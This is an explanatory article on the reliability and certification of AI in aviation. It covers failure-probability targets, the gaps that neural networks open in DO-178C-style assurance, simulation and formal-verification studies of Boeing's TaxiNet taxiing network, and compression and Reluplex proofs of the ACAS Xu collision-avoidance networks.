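# Unexpected Failures of AI in Air and Space Operations, and the Engineering Used to Prevent Them

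## AI in aircraft and spacecraft, and how aviation measures reliability

Artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation and spaceflight is software that interprets sensor data, recommends actions, steers a vehicle or draws up plans. Pilots, controllers and mission staff, or much simpler automation, used to do this work. In perception, a neural network finds runways, signs or obstacles in camera images. Other systems only advise the crew. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, has built a compact neural network that suggests a cruising altitude, which the crew can ignore. Control software moves the vehicle directly through its rudder, throttle or steering. Planning software schedules a spacecraft's observations and manoeuvres in advance, and staff in operations centres use AI to sort reports and compare courses of action. AI is attractive partly because some of these tasks are hard to solve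 with conventional engineering. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives perception in poor visibility as an example. It adds that a network can replace a calculation that would need far more computing power, as it does in the Collins altitude adviser.

### What sets a learned component apart

Much of this software does not use machine learning. Conventional software follows instructions that programmers wrote to meet a stated requirement. Rule-based automation is conventional software that makes decisions, such as an autopilot that levels off at a selected altitude or a planner that searches for a sequence of actions within limits its engineers set. Its rules can combine to produce behavior nobody foresaw, but an investigator can usually find the lines of code responsible.

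Engineers develop a learned component, usually a neural network, differently. They choose a network structure, a set of examples and a measure of error. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the error on the examples is small. The final weights encode a rule for turning inputs into outputs that nobody has written down.

Some authors locate the difference in randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, treats a trained network's output as non-deterministic and concludes that repeating a test cannot verify it. For a network that stops learning before it enters service, that is wrong. Such a network is a fixed function f, as Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025): the same image always produces the same output,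 and if the output is wrong, it is wrong every time. Failures look random only because the world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. If P(x) is the probability that the input x turns up in service, then

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every x for which f(x) is wrong.

The statistical element is in the step from the requirement to the weights. The formula also implies that a failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings, so it can change when the surroundings change, even if the weights stay the same.

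For this reason engineers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions (terrain, light, weather, speed, traffic) in which a system is meant to work. Pai wants it to include how often each kind of input occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a component was trained or designed for and those it encounters in use. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a talk on the first proposals of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Brat describes how easily engineers overlook it. His group at NASA studied networks that identify a path from images. The images in service would probably differ statistically from the training images, and assuming they were alike would make engineers strongly overconfident. The group instead built test sets that differed from the training data by varying amounts and looked for the point at which performance dropped.

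### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

Civil aviation sets reliability targets according to how much harm a failure could cause. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of transport aircraft, defines a failure condition as an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors contribute to. The definition takes account of the phase of flight and outside conditions. Engineers grade each failure condition by severity. The grade determines how often the condition is allowed to happen and the design assurance level, which is how rigorously they must develop the software and electronics involved.

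| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
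| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British authorities who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit for all systems combined of one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a combined limit proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion per flight hour. The figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA states that it is not an accident-rate goal either, and has kept it because the safety that aircraft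 achieve in service remains acceptable.

Besides meeting the numerical requirement, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore duplicate critical equipment, but how much this helps depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or the same bug, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. For this reason, the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

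All this binds transport aircraft. Military aircraft, small drones and spacecraft answer to other rules, although their engineers borrow much of the vocabulary.

### From requirement to code

Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out, but software doesn't fail through wear. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) notes that software faults are present from the first day and cause failures only when some input exposes them. The standards therefore deliberately avoid assigning software a failure probability. Instead, they prescribe a way of working that is stricter when the possible effects of a failure are worse. The FAA's reason for this approach is that nobody can list all the states of a complex system, or run all the tests even if they could list them.

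Three industry documents cover this work: ARP4761A for safety assessment methods, ARP4754B for the development of the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C for the software. For a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign, for example, safety engineers first ask what happens if the warning fails to appear, or appears for no reason, and grade the severity of each case. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the unwanted event, to divide the permitted probability of that event among the hardware parts and assign each part a design assurance level. Next, engineers write the system requirements and use them to develop software requirements, a detailed design, source code and tests.

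DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement, so that the program contains no unrequested functions. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Any code the tests miss indicates a missing requirement, a missing test or an unintended function. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

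The threshold of one in a billion applies to a function such as flight control. Engineers verify that the hardware meets it, but for the software they verify that the developers followed the process. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents this system as a model for AI regulation because it contains exact, verifiable risk thresholds. That description fits the hardware but not the software, which matters a good deal once a neural network replaces the software.

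### Where a trained network breaks the chain

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that develop many aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI. By early 2021 it had more than 500 members, including regulators, aircraft makers and NASA. Its first task was to find out whether the existing standards were adequate for AI. It published its findings, usually called the statement of concerns, in two editions, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported that the committee found the existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

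Engineers can write that a system shall detect a no-entry sign, but they cannot describe what the sign looks like in every light, at every angle and behind every smear on the lens. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by leaders of the committee, gives pedestrian detection as a typical case. The training examples therefore become part of the specification. If the data set is the specification, engineers have nothing to check it against, so they need an independent statement of what the system must do to judge whether the examples are accurate, complete and typical of what the system will meet in service.

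Neural networks also lack traceability. Their source code is short, and their weights determine almost all of their behaviour. Engineers cannot trace a weight to the requirement it serves, or identify weights that serve no requirement.

Code coverage does not show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A conventional program branches, so different tests run different lines, but a neural network performs essentially the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. Neural networks thus lack the check that exposes unintended functions in conventional software, even though such functions are hardest to foresee in neural networks.

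The statement also raises less fundamental problems. Designers and pilots may be unable to interpret what a network does. Its performance is expressed as a probability, and engineers must find a way to combine that with conventional systems that require a definite answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that moving a network from the powerful computers used to train it to a small avionics processor can slightly alter its outputs.

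This removes the evidence regulators normally rely on, though it doesn't prove a network unsafe. The same committee has since worked on ED-324, a new standard for machine learning. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of the alternatives, which found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement in every case its assumptions cover), in-flight monitoring (as in run-time assurance) and limits built into the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

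### How far testing can go

When the development process cannot supply the evidence, test results can supply a fair amount of it for modest reliability targets. Pai gives the example of a no-entry sign detector, which an EASA-style classification would not rate as very critical because the pilots keep their own lookout and a missed warning counts as minor. Starting from the permitted rate of one in 1,000 per flight hour, Pai follows an earlier safety assessment to derive a limit for the learned component of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

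The network looks for the sign in 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent, the binomial distribution puts the chance of seven or more misses, which leave too few detections to confirm the sign, at about 5 in 100,000. That is well within the budget, which the system would reach at a miss rate of about 12.4 per cent. Pai wants the measured rate to lie within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, half the gap between 10 and 12.4, with at most one chance in 1,000 of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the number of test images needed for this at 26,393.

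These images must be independent, however, and so must the 12 that the network receives on the taxiway. Successive frames from one camera show nearly the same scene, and glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 succeed or fail together, the chance of missing the sign is one in ten, 500 times the budget. Brat describes the same problem in test data. Neighbouring video frames were in both the training set and the test set, which made the classifier look better than it was, so his group had to divide the video into blocks separated in time.

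For catastrophic failure conditions the numbers become hopeless. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). After a clean test, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

Showing a failure rate of at most one per billion hours therefore requires T to be 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours a year, so it would need 1,000 years. The same fleet could demonstrate the hazardous target in 10 years, the major target in about five weeks and the minor target in roughly nine hours. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so showing the same rate would take over 50% more hours. Retraining the network produces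 a new function, and hours flown with the old one are at best indirect evidence of the new one's reliability.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation, then considered ways around it. One was to extrapolate from bug fixes, using a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. The trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently, and the experiments gave no grounds for assuming that they do. The same objection applies to neural networks that share training data. Littlewood, in *The Problems of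 Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise judged that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

Computers can now test a neural network on vast numbers of simulated images without waiting for a fleet to fly, and Butler and Finelli conceded that fast testing helps when a system receives its inputs slowly. The failure rate measured this way applies to real flight only if the simulator reproduces the scenes that matter, including rare ones, as often as they occur in flight. Running more simulated hours does not test that assumption.

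Testing has never shown that conventional flight-control software meets the billion-hour target either. Regulators accept it based on its development process, redundancy, and a long service record. A neural network used for flight control would have the same shortage of test hours and much weaker evidence from its development.

### Kinds of failure

A failure rate also does not show the mechanism of failure, and the remedies that might work depend on that mechanism. Seven kinds of mechanism account for most failures of AI and automation in flight, and one accident may involve several.

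- Distribution shift, as defined above, can defeat hand-written software as well as a learned component, because programmers also design for the conditions they expect.
- A wrongly specified goal is a requirement, reward or limit that fails to capture what the designers wanted. The system can satisfy it to the letter and still do harm, and tests against the same requirement will record a success.
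- An approximation error is a wrong output within the operational design domain, where a network departs from the function its makers wanted it to reproduce. Average accuracy can be excellent while such errors persist in a small region of inputs.
- A software or timing fault is a mistake in hand-written code, or in the order or moment at which the parts of a system exchange data.
- A common-cause failure is a single cause that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards or vehicles at once.
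- A harmful interaction occurs when systems that each meet their own requirements produce an unsafe result together. No part need be broken, so a search for broken parts may find nothing.
- Misuse or over-trust is a failure in human use: people operate a system outside its intended conditions, or accept its output without checking it enough. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such output automation bias.

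## TaxiNet, a camera network that steers an aircraft along a runway

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from a camera image, so that the aircraft can steer itself along the centreline. Boeing built it as a simple prototype for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and did not intend to deploy it. Several research groups have since tried different safety methods on versions of TaxiNet, so the methods can be compared fairly directly.

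The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional, hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second:

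steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error,

with the distance in metres and the angles in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres off the line and parallel to it therefore steers back at 3.7 degrees.

Steering moves the aircraft, which changes the next image, a cycle engineers call a closed loop. A wrong estimate from a single image does little harm because the estimate from the next image corrects it. A steady error is worse because the controller stops steering only when its position and heading terms cancel. If the heading estimate is always 2.5 degrees off, the aircraft settles about 1.5 metres from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so this error alone would put it at about the limit.

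### Searching for conditions that break the requirement

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), from Boeing and the University of California, used falsification to look for situations in which TaxiNet fails. Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for conditions in which a system breaks a stated requirement. Boeing gave the university researchers the network without describing its training images, so that they would not know in advance where the images might have gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, the researchers learned the training settings, trained their own version and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round.

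Much research on the weaknesses of neural networks alters individual pixels until the output changes. This team varied six properties of the scene instead:

- the aircraft's starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side
- its starting direction, up to 30 degrees off
- the type of cloud, from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain
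- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

This search is semantic because every point in the search space describes a situation that could occur at an airport. The VerifAI toolkit selected the conditions, and the X-Plane flight simulator generated the camera images and simulated 30 seconds of the aircraft's motion.

An aircraft that starts 8 metres off the line breaks the 1.5-metre rule immediately, whatever the network does. For off-centre starts, the team therefore required the aircraft only to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. They limited the starting positions and angles to ones from which this was always possible. VerifAI also recorded the margin by which each run met or missed the requirement, which made it easier to see how performance changed between conditions.

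Random sampling produced enough failures to look for patterns. The aircraft met the relaxed requirement in 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1 per cent. These rates do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service, because the sampler was as likely to pick a 30-degree starting angle as a straight one.

### Tracing the failures to the network

The team plotted the margin against each of the six properties. The aircraft tracked the line well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. Distance along the runway made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off altogether. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured both the centreline and the edge markings.

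The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the cloud. Glare was an unlikely cause, since performance was very good at noon, the brightest time. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter.

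To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the series once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance rose and fell through the afternoon in the first series, but these swings disappeared when shadows were off. This is the best evidence in the study because only the shadows differed between the two series, which a real airfield would not allow.

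In a second substitution, the team replaced the network's estimates with the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator and repeated the runs that had failed. The aircraft now met the requirement every time. The controller could therefore handle these cases, and the network had caused the failures without any broken sensor or coding error.

### Retraining on the failures

The description of runway conditions that had generated the tests could also generate training images. The team trained three new networks with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original network.

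| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the searched conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Sample weighted towards the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Since the amount of data had not changed, the improvement must have come from what was in the images. The original set had evidently covered too little of a normal day, so the early-morning and shadow failures were cases of distribution shift. After retraining, performance was steady throughout the day and under every type of cloud. The evenly spread sample came from a Halton sequence, which leaves fewer gaps than random sampling. It barely changed the success rate but cut runway departures from 3.9 to 0.6 per cent. However, each row describes a single trained network,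 so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The problem at the crossing was harder to fix. The team took half the images in the weighted sample from the 400 metres around the crossing, up from a fifth. With the network trained on this sample, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line, and elsewhere it tracked the line less well than with the other two retrained networks. The team also trained the first of the new networks further with 20 per cent extra images, all from the crossing, but its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Adding the same number of images from ordinary conditions instead raised the rate to 85 per cent.

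Retraining a network on its failures can therefore make it worse. Shadows and dim light change how the centreline looks, but at the crossing the markings are obscured, so the image may not contain enough information for a good estimate. (Ingenuity, the Mars helicopter, had a similar lack of visual landmarks.) If the information is missing, a second sensor, or a controller that relies on earlier estimates for a few seconds, might help more than further training. Fremont and colleagues did not try either. They judged the remaining 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and suggested more rounds of testing and retraining, more data and a different network structure.

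### Failures that random tests seldom hit

Random runs find common failures quickly, but they can easily miss one that occurs only from a few starting positions. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) calculated all the starting states from which their version of TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway.

They laid a grid over a 150-metre stretch of runway, with 101 values each for distance along the runway, sideways position and heading. At each of the roughly one million grid points, they had X-Plane draw one image, passed it through the network and recorded the steering command. The calculation then worked backwards from the runway's edges, marking a state as unsafe if the command recorded there led to another unsafe state. Many trajectories pass through the same states, so each image could be reused,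 and the analysis took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a separate run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

The unsafe set was unexpectedly large for aircraft that started about 110 metres along the runway, right of centre and at a certain angle. Images from one such run showed that the network responded to a painted strip at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline, so the controller steered towards it and off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally from the same position at 9 pm, when the strip was too dark to see. At 190 metres, the aircraft failed at night because the centreline was invisible, but succeeded in the morning. A random search needed 145 runs on average to find the painted-strip failure once.

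The unsafe set is an approximation because the network's behaviour between grid points is unknown, and each calculation covers only one time of day. Even so, the shape of the set shows engineers where to look for problems. For example, the set was larger to the right of the centreline than to the left. Engineers traced this to the camera's position on the right wing, where it captures less of the runway when the aircraft is on that side.

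### Proof with generated images

Neither method can show that no failures remain. Formal verification can, but it needs a precise description of the possible inputs. ACAS Xu, a network used to keep drones from colliding, takes only a few numbers as input, so a range for each is enough. Nobody can write such a description for a camera network, because it would have to cover every picture that looks like a runway.

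Katz and colleagues approximated this set with a second neural network. They took 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced them to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and trained a generator to produce similar images. Its four inputs are cross-track error, heading error and two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They joined the generator to TaxiNet to form a single network that converts these four inputs into position estimates. The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program bounded the steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the team used these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

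The result guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, pointed within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Simulation checks only a sample of these starting states.

This guarantee is compatible with the earlier failures because it covers a different version of the network, which uses much smaller images, and a looser safety limit: the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centreline, instead of Boeing's 1.5 metres. The training images also came from about 300 to 500 metres along the runway, beyond the painted strip that misled the other version at 110 metres. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest generated one. This is useful for comparing generators, but the training images also came from the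 simulator, so it doesn't show how closely a generator can match real camera images.

Later work has improved the generator but has done less to close this gap. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett replaced the generator's two abstract numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Their smallest model of the taxi scene has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen simulator images better than the original generator, which has 2.76 million. They ran their verification procedure only on a car-braking problem, because another group had already verified the taxi problem. They state that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera. The combined generator and controller remains a standard test case, and *The 7th International Verification of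 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a problem based on it.

### Probabilities instead of proof

Another approach is to ignore the pixels and count errors. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used 11,108 test images from Boeing to measure how often TaxiNet's estimate fell into the right category. It did so 95.7 per cent of the time when the aircraft was heading left but only 51.6 per cent when it was heading right, again perhaps because of the camera's position.

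They then replaced the camera and network with a random draw that produced errors at these rates. At each step, the model draws an estimate, the controller responds and the aircraft moves. A program calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The network's size does not affect this calculation. The team also tested a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images on which an error is likely. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and the network estimated the heading correctly on 76 per cent of these, compared with 70 per cent of all images. In the model, the guard reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway.

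The method assumes that the test images represent the conditions in service and that those conditions do not change. It also draws a new error independently at every step, although successive images are not independent, as was also the case for the no-entry sign detector. Errors that persist from one image to the next do the most damage in a closed loop.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) dealt with part of this by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet put the heading in the right category for 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. For an aircraft that most probably starts on the line and pointing straight, the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, about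 ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for darkness. A single failure rate for TaxiNet would therefore be misleading, and its operational design domain would have to specify the lighting conditions.

Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work out what the network must do to meet it. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues left the network out and calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, given the controller and the aircraft's motion. They could not prove that TaxiNet produces only these sequences, but a monitor can check the network's estimates during taxiing and raise an alarm when they fall outside the safe set. Because the monitor receives only the estimates and not the true position, it must be cautious and will reject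 some harmless sequences. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) had already demonstrated a similar system, in which monitoring compensates for a network that current methods cannot certify.

### Do failures in a simulator count?

The falsification study, the reachability analysis and the proof all relied on X-Plane images. Images from a real camera contain lens dirt, sensor noise, worn paint and surroundings that no simulator reproduces exactly, so the network might fail where it succeeded in simulation, or succeed where it failed.

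Fremont and colleagues reply that the failures they found involve conditions that could easily arise in the real world, unlike carefully altered pixels. Real aircraft do cast shadows and real runways do cross, but the network might not respond to a real shadow as it did to a simulated one. The objection is also weaker against the failures than against the successes, because a simulated failure gives engineers something specific to check with a real camera. The 86 per cent success rate after retraining is harder to apply to real runways, because the team both trained and tested the network in X-Plane.

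How much performance a detector loses between simulated and real images depends partly on how the loss is measured. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often perform significantly worse on real ones, because objects, backgrounds, weather and sensors all differ. The evidence for runways is more encouraging. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and other researchers at Airbus and in Toulouse trained detectors to find a runway in an image and tested them on real photographs from eight airports that were not in the training data. The scores are average precision, which measures how closely the predicted boxes match the runway, out of a maximum of 100.

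| Training images | Real daytime photographs | Real night photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| X-Plane 12, daytime only | 59.0 | not reported |
| X-Plane 12, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real daytime plus X-Plane 12 day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

In daytime tests, training on simulated images alone worked as well as training on real ones, and mixing the two worked better than either. The night results matter more for safety. None of the detectors had been trained on real images of a runway at night, but training on simulated night images almost tripled the score. Simulation can help prepare a network for conditions that are dangerous or expensive to photograph, although the night scores remained far below the daytime ones.

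The comparison somewhat favours simulation, because the simulated images outnumbered the real ones ten to one and came from 199 airports instead of 19. The detector had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so even the simulation-only version had learned from real images. Drawing a box around a runway is also easier than estimating a position to within 1.5 metres. Nobody has published an equivalent test of TaxiNet's failures, with the same shadows and crossings in front of a real camera.

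Another reply is to measure how similar the real and simulated images are. *PASS* (2026), a paper on a simulator for landing approaches in very low visibility, describes the usual technique, which is to run both sets of images through a large general-purpose vision network and compare the resulting internal values statistically. A mismatch can expose a poor simulator, but a good match is weaker evidence, since the general-purpose network may be insensitive to the detail that misleads the network steering the aircraft.

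### Taxiing and landing by camera today

Most recent research has moved from taxiing to landing, where a network locates the runway ahead and software calculates the aircraft's position from it. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a data set for this task, cites realistic flight and simulator trials as evidence that landing by vision alone is technically feasible. It also finds that most studies use private data or a single simulator, and rarely describe the operational design domain in detail. Results from different groups are therefore hard to compare, and a regulator could not tell from them when the system should be switched off.

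Landing networks have one safety advantage over TaxiNet, which is that their outputs can be checked against each other. TaxiNet produces only two numbers, and a wrong pair looks much like a right one. A landing network can mark several points on the runway, such as its corners, and since the runway's shape is known, a badly placed point will be inconsistent with the others. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines such a consistency check with an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. The check resembles the one satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. It would probably not catch a network that marked all the corners of the wrong runway, because those points would be consistent with each other.

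*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that good results on unseen test images cannot be enough for certification, and proposes monitoring a landing network's internal features. In principle, this could reveal, before the aircraft goes off course, that the network is relying on a shadow or a painted strip. The paper acknowledges that a modern network's decisions still cannot be fully explained.

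Automated taxiing has reached real runways, with pilots in charge. In early 2025, Boeing worked with NASA to test an "auto taxi" function on a Cessna Caravan at Moffett Federal Airfield in California (Boeing, 2025). Engineers on the ground converted controllers' spoken instructions into digital ones and sent them to the aircraft. The crew confirmed them, then either steered by hand or watched while the system steered. Boeing describes the system's inputs only as "sensors and advanced systems", so the trials don't show that a network like TaxiNet can do the job. The company plans more laboratory and field tests, and says that trials on a commercial jetliner may follow.

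## ACAS Xu, neural networks that tell drones how to avoid a collision

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that airliners carry. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS Xu looks up its advice, such as a turn or a descent, in large tables. Researchers proposed replacing the table for turns with small neural networks that approximate it using about a thousandth of the memory.

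The ACAS Xu networks are a research prototype, but they have become one of the most popular test cases for formal verification. They suit it because, unlike TaxiNet, each network takes only five numbers as input.

### Computing the advice

Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control, and it acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. TCAS uses hand-written rules that project both aircraft's paths in straight lines. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

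ACAS X replaces most of these rules with an optimisation. Engineers describe an encounter as a state, estimate how likely each state is to follow from another, and assign costs. A collision costs a great deal. An alert, a stronger alert or a reversal of direction costs much less, but enough to discourage unnecessary ones. The expected cost of giving advisory a in state s is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × the lowest C(s′, b) over all b,

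where c is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and b is the advisory given then. Each cost depends on later ones, so the calculation, known as dynamic programming, starts at the moment of collision and works backwards. It produces a table with a cost for every advisory in every state, and in flight the system chooses the cheapest. The probabilities allow for another aircraft that accelerates at random and for a slow response to the advice.

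For turns, seven quantities describe the state:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the intruder's direction, measured from the drone's nose
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

ACAS Xu can give five advisories. Clear of conflict means no turn, weak left and weak right mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean a turn of 3 degrees per second. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

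### From one table to 45 networks

The table for turns covers 120 million states, with five scores for each. It fills more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers cut its size by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted the table to fit on existing certified hardware and judged anything below 120 megabytes small enough. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, they trained a network to predict the scores. Its roughly 600,000 weights take up 2.4 megabytes.

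The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so even a small prediction error can swap them. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across all states, including the many in which no turn is needed, the network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of cases.

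The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as input. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 led to 1.85 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Two changes to the training data reduced this rate to 1.45, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

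On average, then, the compressed system was about as safe as the original, but the average doesn't show where the wrong advisories are or whether several can occur in a row.

### What the first proofs established

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove statements about these networks. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If engineers knew which sums were positive, the rest would be linear algebra, but 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations.

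The Reluplex program searches for an input that would break a stated property. It lets some units temporarily violate the positive-or-zero rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into separate cases only when the repairs keep failing. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between any test points. (The program used ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors left a small gap in this guarantee.)

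The Reluplex team checked ten properties and proved most of them. One proof showed that 42 networks never give a clear-of-conflict advisory when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. One search ran out of time, and another found an error. After a weak left turn, with the aircraft far apart vertically, a network could give an advisory that disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the team expected to correct it by retraining.

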